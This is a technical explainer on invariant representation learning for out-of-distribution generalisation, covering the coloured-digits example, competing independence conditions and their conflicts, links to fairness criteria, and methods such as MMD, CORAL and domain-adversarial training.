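# Learning representations that are independent of the environment: the objective, its versions and its limits for out-of-distribution generalisation

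## What is the objective, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Machine-learning models often predict well on data like their training data and badly on data from a new source. Invariant representation learning is a family of methods for reducing this gap. A model trains on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, cameras or years, and learns to condense each input into a summary that keeps what helps to predict the label and drops what varies with the source. The reasoning is that if the summary works equally well at every hospital in the training data, it may also work at a new one.

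*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a set of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Testing it on held-out photographs from the same collection would not reveal the problem, because the link between animal and landscape holds there too. The landscape is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes from place to place. The animal's shape is a *stable feature*, whose relation to the label stays the same.

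Such failures also occur in practice. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes medical systems that do not carry over from one hospital to other health centres, and self-driving systems that perform poorly in unfamiliar light or weather. The standard theory of machine learning does not cover these cases because it assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation system trained on United Nations documents. The theory applies when the system translates new UN documents, but not when it translates requests from ordinary users, which contain slang and shorter sentences.

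### Environments and representations

An *environment*, which many papers call a *domain*, is a source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) gives the example of patients' blood samples, where a machine measures the cells and an expert labels them by type. Each patient is an environment, and the mix of cell types can differ dramatically between patients. The variable E records which environment an example came from.

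A *representation* Z is the output of a learned function of the input, Z = Φ(X). For a photograph, Z might be a list of a few hundred numbers computed by the inner layers of a network. A classifier w then predicts the label from Z alone, so it cannot use any information that Φ discards. The whole model is f(X) = w(Φ(X)).

*Ordinary training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, puts the examples from all environments in one pool and picks the model with the lowest average loss:

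minimise (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of pooled examples and ℓ measures the error on one of them. E appears nowhere in the formula.

*Domain generalisation* means training on several environments and testing on one from which no data were available, as when a cell classifier has to work on next month's patients. *Domain adaptation* is easier, because some data from the test environment, usually unlabelled, are available in training. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a spam filter. The developer trains it on earlier users' email, then adapts it to a new user whose messages are available but unlabelled. Muandet and colleagues object that adaptation has to start afresh for every new patient, which may take more time than a clinic has.

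### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a synthetic dataset that shows the failure with exact probabilities. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and gave each image a provisional label of 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flipped this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label Y, so the digit's shape agrees with Y 75% of the time in every environment. They then coloured each image red or green to match Y, but flipped the colour with probability 0.1 in one training environment, 0.2 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

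Suppose that the two labels are equally common and that the training environments are the same size. A rule that predicts from colour alone and a rule that predicts from shape alone then have these accuracies:

| Rule | Training, colour agrees 90% | Training, colour agrees 80% | Training, pooled | Test, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

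Ordinary training still fails when it can use both shape and colour. When the two point to different labels in the pooled data, colour is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule follows colour in every such case and makes the same predictions as a rule based on colour alone. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and also puts the error of ordinary training at 90% once the link between colour and label flips.

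Real networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. Over ten runs, ordinary training gave Arjovsky and colleagues an average accuracy of 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. The test figure is a little above the 10% expected from colour alone, presumably because the networks made some use of shape. When they removed the colour from the images, ordinary training gave 73.5% in training and 73.0% in the test. The network could therefore learn shape, the stable feature, but colour gave higher accuracy in training when it was available.

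More data would not solve the problem for the coloured digits, although it would for the cows. Arjovsky points out that a cow's shape always identifies it, while a green background does so only most of the time, so with unlimited photographs ordinary training would learn to rely on shape. Large networks rely on the background because their data are limited and grass is simpler to detect than a cow. In the coloured digits, the 25% label noise makes colour, the spurious feature, the better predictor in training, however many images there are.

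The only sign that colour is an unreliable predictor is that its agreement with the label changes from 90% to 80% between the training environments, while shape's agreement stays the same. Pooling the data removes this sign, leaving only a single figure of 85%. Arjovsky and colleagues criticise MNIST itself for the same reason. Its creators carefully shuffled digits from different writers into similar training and test sets, which discarded the information about what is stable across writers.

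Using the clue requires an assumption about unseen environments. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows with a short argument that some such assumption is unavoidable. For any classifier a method produces for a two-class problem, there is a possible environment in which every label is the opposite of the classifier's prediction, so the classifier is always wrong there. Invariance methods assume that a relation that stays the same across the training environments will also stay the same in the test environment.

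Arjovsky argues that ordinary training is essentially the best choice if the test environments come from the same random process as the training environments, only average error matters, and nothing else is known about the problem. Much of the research on invariance uses a harsher standard, the error in the worst environment that might occur. On the three environments above, the worst-case error is 90% for the colour rule and 25% for the shape rule.

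### Stating the objective

The objective needs a measure of how much a representation reveals about the label. *Mutual information*, I(Z;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing Z, and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. A label with two equally common values has one bit of uncertainty. In the pooled coloured digits, knowing the shape removes 0.19 bits of this uncertainty, knowing the colour removes 0.39, and knowing both removes 0.49.

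Maximising I(Z;Y) with no further condition is equivalent to ordinary classifier training. Classifiers usually minimise the cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving the true label a low probability. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) notes that the lowest cross-entropy any classifier can reach from Z is exactly H(Y | Z). Since H(Y) does not depend on the model, lowering this minimum is the same as raising I(Z;Y). In the coloured digits, a representation trained this way keeps the colour.

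High mutual information between a feature and the label does not guarantee good predictions in a new environment. In the test environment, colour carries 0.53 bits of information about the label, more than in the training pool. But the relation between colour and label is reversed, so a classifier that learned to rely on colour in training usually predicts the wrong label.

The objective also relies on independence. Two variables are independent when knowing one reveals nothing about the other, or equivalently when their mutual information is zero. They are *conditionally independent* given a third variable if, once the third is known, knowing one reveals nothing more about the other. In the pooled digits, shape and colour point to the same label 67.5% of the time, more often than chance, because both depend on the label. Among images with the same label, however, shape reveals nothing about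 colour, which is written shape ⟂ colour | Y.

With these pieces the objective is short:

maximise I(Z;Y) over representations Z = Φ(X), subject to Z being independent of E

Papers define the condition differently. Zhao and colleagues require I(Z;E) = 0, so that Z contains no information about the environment. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) instead requires the probability of each label given Z to be the same in every environment, and calls the solution the maximal invariant predictor. In the coloured digits, half the images in each environment are red, so colour alone is independent of E and meets the first condition. Only a condition that also involves the label rules it out. Under such a condition the best representation is the shape, which carries 0.19 bits about the label and gives 75% accuracy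 in every environment.

Exact independence is hard to impose on a neural network, so in practice researchers mostly replace the condition with a penalty:

maximise I(Z;Y) − λ · D(Z,E)

D is a measure of dependence between the representation and the environment, and it is zero when the chosen condition holds. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the objective penalises dependence. At λ = 0 the formula reduces to ordinary training, and as λ grows the solution approaches that of the constrained problem. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) states the objective this way, with D as the information that Z carries about the environment once the label is known, summed over pairs of environments. For regression, where the label is a number, Zhao and colleagues use explained variance instead of information. Their version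 maximises the variance in Y that Z accounts for, minus λ times the variance in E that Z accounts for.

The coloured digits show how large λ may need to be. With the measure that Nguyen and colleagues use, a representation that keeps both shape and colour scores 0.49 − 0.014λ, and one that keeps only shape scores 0.19, so dropping colour raises the score only when λ exceeds about 21. The penalty on colour is small because colour agrees with the label at similar rates in the training environments, 90% and 80%. Given an image's label, its colour therefore provides only 0.014 bits of information about which environment it came from. With a smaller λ, the objective favours keeping colour, even though the difference between those rates is evidence that colour is spurious.

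### Why the objective needs both parts

Leaving out the independence condition gives ordinary training, with the results described above. Leaving out I(Z;Y) is worse, because the objective then allows a representation that maps every image to the same constant, Z = c. This representation has the same distribution in every environment and reveals nothing about E, so it satisfies every version of the independence condition. But it also reveals nothing about Y, so a classifier that uses it can only guess, which gives 50% accuracy on the coloured digits. Zhao and colleagues call this the "informationless" regime. Arjovsky and colleagues make the equivalent point about regression, where a prediction that uses no features is invariant but weak.

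Something close to this happens with real data. Ben-David and colleagues studied a program that tags each word with its grammatical function. They trained it on labelled text from the *Wall Street Journal*, using no labels from the biomedical abstracts on which they wanted it to work. They compared three representations: the raw features, a random projection of them onto 200 dimensions, and structural correspondence learning, which relates words to a small set of features common in both kinds of text. For each representation, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two sources apart and converted its error into a distance, from 0 if it did no better than chance to 2 if it separated them perfectly.

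| Representation | Training loss | Distance between sources | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the two sources almost as hard to tell apart as structural correspondence learning did, but its error was more than twice as high because it also scrambled the information about grammar. In this experiment, structural correspondence learning kept most of the label information and had an error about four percentage points lower than the raw features. The random projection's error was about thirty points higher than that of the raw features, even though the raw features left the distance between the sources near its maximum.

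### Where the objective came from

Ben-David and colleagues (2007) proposed trading off training error against the distance between two environments. Muandet and colleagues (2013) extended the idea to unseen environments. In 2015, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues presented domain-adversarial training in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, and Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen presented invariant causal prediction in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Both papers appeared in journals in 2016. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation in 2019.

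## Independent of the environment in which sense?

"Independent of the environment" may mean any of three conditions. Marginal independence requires the representation to have the same distribution in every environment. Class-conditional independence requires this within each class, and predictive invariance requires the probability of each label given the representation to be the same in every environment. The choice matters because methods that enforce different conditions often contradict one another, as Wang and Veitch (2022) point out in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*.

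Wang and Veitch discuss a system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the eye's blood vessels. The system ran in 11 clinics in Thailand that differed in room lighting, camera condition and use of dilating eye drops, all of which affect the photographs. Suppose also that the disease is more common at some clinics than at others.

### What each condition allows and rules out

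*Marginal independence*, Z ⟂ E, requires the representation to have the same distribution in every environment:

P(Z = z | E = e) = P(Z = z) for all z and e, or equivalently I(Z;E) = 0

Under this condition, Z contains no information about which clinic a photograph came from. This rules out a feature that records the lighting. It also rules out one that records damaged blood vessels, because damage is more frequent where the disease is more common. But the condition does not include Y, so a feature can satisfy it even if its relation to the label reverses from one environment to the next.

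*Class-conditional independence*, Z ⟂ E | Y, applies the same requirement within each class:

P(Z = z | Y = y, E = e) = P(Z = z | Y = y) for all z, y and e, or I(Z;E | Y) = 0

I(Z;E | Y) is the number of bits that Z reveals about the environment to someone who already knows the label. Z may now carry information about the clinic if the diagnosis would give the same information. The blood-vessel feature therefore passes if the clinics differ only in how common the disease is, but fails if patients with the disease tend to have more advanced damage at one clinic. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, count this as a drawback when the groups are patients of different sex or race. To satisfy the condition, a model would have to give the same representation to patients from different groups whose illness differs in severity.

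*Predictive invariance*, Y ⟂ E | Z, requires each value of the representation to imply the same label probabilities everywhere:

P(Y = y | Z = z, E = e) = P(Y = y | Z = z) for all y, z and e, or I(Y;E | Z) = 0

Once Z is known, learning which clinic a patient attends would not change the predicted probability of disease. The frequency of a feature can vary freely between clinics, so one may see twice as much vessel damage as another. But if 70% of patients with a certain pattern of damage have the disease at one clinic, 70% must have it at every clinic where the pattern occurs.

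Arjovsky and colleagues define invariance slightly differently, as the existence of one classifier on top of Z that is optimal in every environment. For the cross-entropy and squared-error losses, this means that the environments must have the same average label at each value of Z they share. With two labels coded 0 and 1, the average is the probability of label 1, so the two definitions agree. In regression, their definition is weaker because it allows the noise around the average to differ between environments.

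Predictive invariance places no constraint on a value of Z that occurs in only one environment, because that value cannot be compared across environments. Suppose that each clinic's camera leaves a recognisable mark on its photographs and that Z keeps the mark. Every value of Z then occurs in only one clinic, so predictive invariance holds whatever else Z contains. Marginal and class-conditional independence both rule out such a representation.

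### The conditions on the coloured digits

A representation that encodes only colour satisfies marginal independence, because half the images in each training environment are red. This would remain true if the test environment were included, because half its images are also red, even though colour mostly indicates the wrong label there.

Colour fails the other two conditions. Among images with label 1, 90% are red in one training environment and 80% in the other, which violates class-conditional independence. Among red images, 90% have label 1 in one environment and 80% in the other, which violates predictive invariance.

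The table gives each violation as the mutual information, in bits, that the condition requires to be zero. The information about the label is calculated for the pooled training data.

| Representation | Information about the label | Marginal violation | Class-conditional violation | Predictive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 0.39 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
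| Shape and colour | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.012 |

Keeping both features slightly violates marginal independence, because shape and colour indicate the same label in 70% of images in one environment and 65% in the other. Among representations computed from these two features, only a constant, shape alone and colour alone satisfy marginal independence exactly. Of these three, colour carries the most information about the label, so the objective selects colour under this condition. Under either of the other conditions, it selects shape.

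Class-conditional independence and predictive invariance lead to the same answer here partly because shape does not fully determine the label. If the 25% label noise were removed, it would. Knowing the environment would then add nothing to a prediction from both shape and colour, so predictive invariance would no longer rule out keeping the colour. Class-conditional independence would still rule it out, by the same 0.014 bits. The noise-free case is not unusual, as Ahuja and colleagues argue that in most datasets labelled by people, the labels depend only on the stable features.

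### What changes when label frequencies differ

Shape meets all three conditions only because nothing about the digits or the labels changes between the environments. For the digits without their colours, let Z be the shape, which is "low" for 0 to 4 and "high" for 5 to 9. We can unbalance one of the two environments in two ways.

If the share of label 1 rises from 50% to 80% in one environment while shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time within each class, class-conditional independence still holds but predictive invariance does not. A high digit then has label 1 with probability 92% in that environment, compared with 75% in the balanced one.

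The other is to raise the share of high digits from 50% to 80% and then generate the labels as before, by flipping 25% of them. A high digit still has label 1 with probability 75% in both environments, so predictive invariance holds. Class-conditional independence fails, because 92% of the images with label 1 show a high digit in the unbalanced environment and 75% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching representations within each class could in principle solve the coloured digits as well as their own method does, but would fail if the mix of digits changed.

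| What changes | Information label gives about environment | Marginal violation | Class-conditional violation | Predictive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label frequencies | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Digit frequencies | 0.017 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0 |

Shape fails marginal independence under both changes. It meets one of the other two conditions, depending on the kind of change. Wang and Veitch trace this difference to the causal relations between inputs and labels.

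The numbers in each row obey an identity that Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, use in one of their proofs:

I(Z;E) + I(Y;E | Z) = I(Y;E) + I(Z;E | Y)

Both sides equal the information that Z and Y together provide about the environment. The left side is the information from Z plus what Y adds, and the right side is the information from Y plus what Z adds. In the second row, for example, 0.017 + 0.056 = 0.073 + 0.

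### Why the conditions conflict

**Marginal independence with predictive invariance.** No representation can satisfy both conditions if label frequencies differ between environments. When both conditions hold, the left side of the identity is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so both terms on the right must also be zero. One of them is I(Y;E), which is zero only if each label has the same frequency in every environment.

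The identity also limits how close a representation can come to satisfying both the marginal and predictive conditions, because the two violations must add up to at least I(Y;E). This minimum is 0.073 bits when label 1 makes up 50% of one environment and 80% of the other.

**Marginal with class-conditional independence.** Suppose that there are two labels. Write pₑ for the share of label 1 in environment e, and q₁(z) and q₀(z) for the probability of the value z within each class. Class-conditional independence means that q₁ and q₀ do not depend on the environment, so

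P(Z = z | E = e) = pₑ q₁(z) + (1 − pₑ) q₀(z) = q₀(z) + pₑ (q₁(z) − q₀(z))

Marginal independence requires this probability to be the same in every environment. If pₑ differs between two environments, this holds only if q₁(z) = q₀(z) for every z. The representation then has the same distribution in both classes, so I(Z;Y) = 0 and Z is useless for predicting the label. For example, a feature that is more frequent in sick patients will be more frequent overall in clinics where more patients are sick. Only features that are equally frequent in sick and healthy patients avoid this.

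The conclusion no longer follows when there are three or more classes. Suppose a feature appears in 90% of examples of class A, 50% of class B and 10% of class C in every environment. One environment contains the classes in equal shares, and another contains 10% A, 80% B and 10% C. The feature appears in 50% of all examples in both environments, so it satisfies both conditions even though the class frequencies differ. It also still helps to predict the class. This example contradicts the claim by Parikh and colleagues that the conflict extends to several classes whenever the frequencies differ.

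**Class-conditional independence with predictive invariance.** Bayes' rule, applied within one environment, gives the odds of label 1 against label 0 after seeing Z = z:

P(Y=1 | z, e) / P(Y=0 | z, e) = [P(z | Y=1, e) / P(z | Y=0, e)] × [P(Y=1 | e) / P(Y=0 | e)]

Predictive invariance makes the left side the same in every environment, and class-conditional independence does the same for the first factor on the right. If every combination of label and representation value has positive probability in every environment, none of these quantities is zero or infinite. The last factor, the odds between the two labels, must then also be the same in every environment. The same argument applies to each pair of labels, so Y ⟂ E for any number of classes.

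In the digits, a high shape multiplies the odds of label 1 by 0.75/0.25 = 3. When the labels are balanced, the odds rise from 1 to 3, or a probability of 75%. When 80% of the labels are 1, the odds rise from 4 to 12, or a probability of 92%. The shape provides the same evidence in both environments, but the starting odds differ.

The argument fails when Z determines Y. If an animal's shape always identifies it as a cow or a camel, one of the probabilities in each ratio is zero, and the starting odds no longer matter. A representation that records only "cow" or "camel" satisfies both conditions, even if cows make up 50% of the animals in one environment and 80% in another. But it is not marginally independent of the environment, because it contains exactly as much information about the environment as the label does.

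With two labels, both conditions can hold under different label frequencies only if Z predicts Y perfectly. Benger and Ligett give an example with eight labels where perfect prediction isn't needed. It amounts to tossing a coin three times, with the environment setting the chance of heads at 1/2 or 1/4. The label Y is the exact sequence of results, and Z is the number of heads. The sequence determines the number of heads, so once Y is known, Z gives no further information about the environment. Given two heads, each of the three possible sequences has probability 1/3 in both environments, and sequences are also equally likely given any other number of heads. Both conditions therefore hold, even though the label frequencies differ and Z does not determine Y.

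### When labels are balanced, and when the input says too little

If label frequencies are the same in every environment, I(Y;E) = 0 and the identity becomes

I(Z;E) + I(Y;E | Z) = I(Z;E | Y)

When label frequencies are equal across environments, class-conditional independence implies the other two conditions. Marginal independence alone does not imply class-conditional independence, as the colour example shows. Wang and Veitch report that researchers using invariant risk minimisation routinely equalise label frequencies across training environments, often without documenting it. This removes the conflict between the conditions in the training data, but researchers cannot do the same for a new environment whose labels are unknown.

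When frequencies do differ, predictive invariance may be impossible even on its own. Z is computed from the input X, so it cannot reveal more about the environment than X does. The identity therefore gives

I(Y;E | Z) ≥ I(Y;E) − I(X;E)

If the label contains more information about the environment than the input does, no representation of that input satisfies predictive invariance. This happens in the table row where label frequencies change. If the image contains only the shape, it provides 0.017 bits about the environment while the label provides 0.073, so every representation violates predictive invariance by at least 0.056 bits. A constant representation satisfies predictive invariance on the coloured digits but fails here, because with Z constant the condition reduces to Y ⟂ E, which is false whenever label frequencies differ.

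### The same conditions in algorithmic fairness

Research on fairness uses the same mathematics to compare groups of people. The environment E becomes a sensitive attribute A, such as race or sex, and the representation becomes a score R, such as a credit score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, organise the many proposed criteria around three:

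| Condition on a representation | Fairness criterion | What it requires of a yes-or-no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal independence | Independence, R ⟂ A | The same acceptance rate in every group |
| Class-conditional independence | Separation, R ⟂ A given Y | The same true-positive and false-positive rates |
| Predictive invariance | Sufficiency, Y ⟂ A given R | The same share of correct decisions among acceptances, and among rejections |

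The textbook proves the same three conflicts, and again proves the one between independence and separation only for two labels. It traces similar criteria to work on educational testing in the 1960s and 1970s. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) starts from invariant learning and connects it to fairness. If the environments are sensitive groups and Z is a single number, the penalty used in practice for invariant risk minimisation reduces the violation of sufficiency.

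The criteria apply to a model's final score, whereas the conditions on Z apply to an intermediate step. If Z satisfies marginal or class-conditional independence, any prediction computed from Z does too, but this is not guaranteed for predictive invariance. Benger and Ligett prove that further processing cannot increase a violation of separation, but that it can discard so much information that no later step can restore sufficiency. In the digits example, when only the digit frequencies change, shape satisfies predictive invariance, but a classifier that ignores the shape and always gives the same output does not.

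Barocas and colleagues also argue that ordinary training often approximately satisfies sufficiency without an explicit constraint. The best possible score, the probability of the label given all the inputs, satisfies it whenever the group can be determined from the inputs. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups, meaning that in each group, about 70% of people with a score of 70% had the predicted outcome.

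This is the same loophole as with the camera marks, but its consequences differ between the two fields. A lender will usually meet the same groups after training, so a score that depends on recognising them can remain calibrated. A new clinic is a group absent from the training data, so satisfying predictive invariance by recognising the old clinics gives no evidence of how the model will perform there.

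Parikh and colleagues measured the conflicts on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They removed half of the positive examples from one group to make label frequencies differ more, then compared ordinary training with a method that enforces either marginal or class-conditional independence. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The results for Dutch, one of the tabular datasets, follow.

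| Training on Dutch | AUROC | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap in error rates | Gap in precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Marginal independence | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Class-conditional independence | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct, so the gap in precision is one measure of how far sufficiency fails. Each condition nearly closed the gap it should close in theory. Marginal independence also greatly reduced accuracy and made the other gaps much wider.

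Dutch is the clearest case. Marginal independence widened the gap in error rates on four of the seven tasks but narrowed it on the other three, including both X-ray tasks. This is consistent with the proofs, which show that a useful representation cannot close both gaps completely when label frequencies differ. They don't show that closing one must widen the other. The method also removed less group information on the X-ray tasks, where a classifier could still predict the patient's group from the representation with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.52 on Dutch.

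Parikh and colleagues also tested what happens when label frequencies change after training, while the inputs within each class and group stay the same. A fixed model that satisfies class-conditional independence still satisfies it after the change, because the condition does not depend on label frequencies. A model that satisfies marginal independence can lose it. They trained models on groups with equal label frequencies, then tested them on data from which they had removed 75% of one group's positive examples. With marginal independence, the gap in acceptance rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional independence, the gap in error rates stayed small, at 0.05 before the change and 0.03 after.

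## How is a network trained to remove information about the environment?

To penalise dependence between the representation Z and the environment E, a training program has to estimate it from a small batch of examples. Mutual information is hard to estimate in this way when Z is a list of hundreds of numbers, because nobody knows its distribution and hardly any value of Z occurs twice. Practical methods therefore use a substitute. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, give a template that many of them share:

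minimise (average prediction loss) + λ · d(P₁(Z), P₂(Z))

P₁(Z) and P₂(Z) are the distributions of the representation in two environments, and d is a distance between them. With more environments, the penalty can be the sum of the distances between all pairs. Most of these methods come from domain adaptation, where the second environment is the unlabelled test environment, whereas in domain generalisation both are training environments. Reducing the distance to zero gives marginal independence, and reducing it to zero within each class gives class-conditional independence.

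### Distances computed by a formula

A *kernel* is a function k(z, z′) that measures how similar two representations are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²), equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its width σ sets how quickly it falls. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, uses a kernel to compare two environments:

MMD² = (average k within environment 1) + (average k within environment 2) − 2 · (average k between the two)

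If both environments have the same distribution, two examples from different environments are on average as similar as two from the same one, so the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD as the largest difference in a function's average value between the two environments, over all functions in a certain class. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

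Muandet and colleagues built a method for unseen environments on this idea, without a neural network. They measure how far each environment's average, in the space that the kernel defines, lies from the average of all environments. For two environments, this "distributional variance" is a quarter of MMD². The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the kernel between every pair of training inputs, and a second kernel between every pair of labels.
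2. Look for a few new features, each a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. The weights maximise a ratio, with the features' relation to the label on top and the distributional variance plus a complexity term underneath.
3. Find the best weights by solving an eigenvalue problem, which takes a single matrix calculation.
4. Train any ordinary classifier on the new features. For a new patient, compute the similarities to the training examples and apply the same weights, with no retraining.

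The calculation finds the best solution directly, whereas training a neural network approaches one in small steps. But the matrix has an entry for every pair of examples, so 100,000 images would need ten billion entries. The features also depend on a kernel that the researcher chooses in advance.

In *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015), Long, Cao and colleagues instead added MMD² to the training loss of an image network. They froze its first three layers, which compute general features such as edges, and applied the penalty to the last three, which are the most specific to the training data. They estimated MMD² from groups of four examples, two from each environment, so that computing time grows in proportion to the number of examples rather than its square. They also combined several kernels, because the choice of kernel determines which differences MMD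 can detect.

*Correlation alignment*, or CORAL, is simpler. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, penalise the difference between the covariance matrices C₁ and C₂ of the representation in the two environments:

CORAL loss = (1/4d²) · (sum of the squared differences between the entries of C₁ and C₂)

The number of features is d. The formula does not include the average of each feature, although the version of CORAL in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark also matches the averages. Sun and Saenko warn that a network trained on this penalty alone could map every image to the same point, so they chose λ to make the CORAL loss and the classification loss about equal at the end of training. When they set λ to zero, the distance between the covariances grew to at least 100 times its value with the penalty, which means that ordinary training had made the two environments easier to tell apart.

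Two environments can have equal means and covariances and still differ completely. Suppose that Z is a single number with these probabilities:

| Value of Z | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Environment B | 1/8 | 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/8 |

Z has mean 0 and variance 1 in both environments, so the CORAL loss is zero. But no value of Z occurs in both environments, so Z determines the environment. If the environments are the same size, I(Z;E) is one bit, its maximum. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) lists CORAL's restriction to second-order statistics as a limitation, but reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

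MMD does detect the difference, but how strongly depends on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.15. With a width of 10, the kernel treats all five values as nearly identical, and MMD² is about 0.00000002, which a training program could not distinguish from zero in a finite batch.

### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin and colleagues replace the formula with a second classifier, the *adversary*, which tries to predict the environment from Z. If it fails, the environments presumably look alike. Their network has three parts: the feature extractor Φ, which computes Z; the label classifier w; and the adversary a. Training looks for a solution to

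min over Φ and w, max over a, of [ L_Y(Φ, w) − λ · L_E(Φ, a) ]

L_Y is the loss in predicting the label and L_E is the adversary's loss in predicting the environment. Because L_E has a minus sign, maximising over a makes the adversary as accurate as possible. Minimising over Φ favours features that help to predict the label and make the adversary's predictions worse.

One training step, with learning rate μ, goes like this:

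1. Draw a batch of examples from each environment and compute Z for all of them.
2. Compute L_Y on the examples that have labels and L_E on all examples.
3. Update the label classifier: w ← w − μ · ∂L_Y/∂w
4. Update the adversary: a ← a − μλ · ∂L_E/∂a
5. Update the feature extractor: Φ ← Φ − μ · (∂L_Y/∂Φ − λ · ∂L_E/∂Φ)

This training differs from that of an ordinary network with two outputs only in the minus sign inside the last bracket. Ganin and colleagues produce the minus sign with a *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the adversary. The layer passes Z to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −1 on its way back to the feature extractor. Standard software can handle the rest of the training.

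Suppose that Z is one number and that the adversary estimates the probability of environment 1 as 1/(1 + e^(−uz)), with u = 1. For an example from environment 1 with z = 2, its estimate is 0.88. The derivative of its loss is −0.12 with respect to z and −0.24 with respect to u. With μ = λ = 1, the adversary's update raises u to 1.24, which makes its estimate more confident. The reversed gradient pushes z down towards 0, where the estimate is 0.5, whereas an unreversed gradient would push z up and make the example easier to recognise.

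Ganin and colleagues illustrated the method on two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The second environment contained the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. After adversarial training, the network's hidden layer mixed the rotated points evenly among the original ones, and the network classified both sets perfectly, whereas an ordinary network made errors on the rotated points.

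### Why a fooled adversary proves little

The adversary's loss has a precise relation to mutual information. Let a(e | z) be the probability that the adversary gives to environment e after receiving z. Its average cross-entropy, in bits, is

CE(a) = H(E | Z) + average over Z of KL( P(E | Z) ‖ a(E | Z) )

H(E | Z) is the uncertainty about the environment that remains once Z is known. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they agree. Subtracting both sides from H(E) gives

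H(E) − CE(a) = I(Z;E) − (average KL) ≤ I(Z;E)

The left side is therefore only a lower bound on the information that Z contains about the environment. If an adversary does no better than guessing, CE(a) = H(E) and the bound reduces to I(Z;E) ≥ 0, which is always true.

With an ideal adversary, the KL term is zero and the bound is exact. *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) proves an equivalent result for any number of equally weighted environments. The ideal adversary gives each environment a probability proportional to how often z occurs there, and the training objective then reaches its optimum only when the distributions match exactly. The guarantee requires this adversary at every step.

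A weak adversary can fail to detect any of the information that Z contains about the environment. In the example with environments A and B, suppose that the adversary is a logistic regression on Z. Because Z has the same mean in both environments, the best fit predicts a probability of 50% for every value. Its cross-entropy is one bit, so the bound is zero, although Z determines the environment completely. Adding (z² − 1)² as an input would let the adversary identify the environment of every example, because this quantity is 0 in A and 1 or 9 in B. Adding z² alone would not help, because its mean is 1 in both environments.

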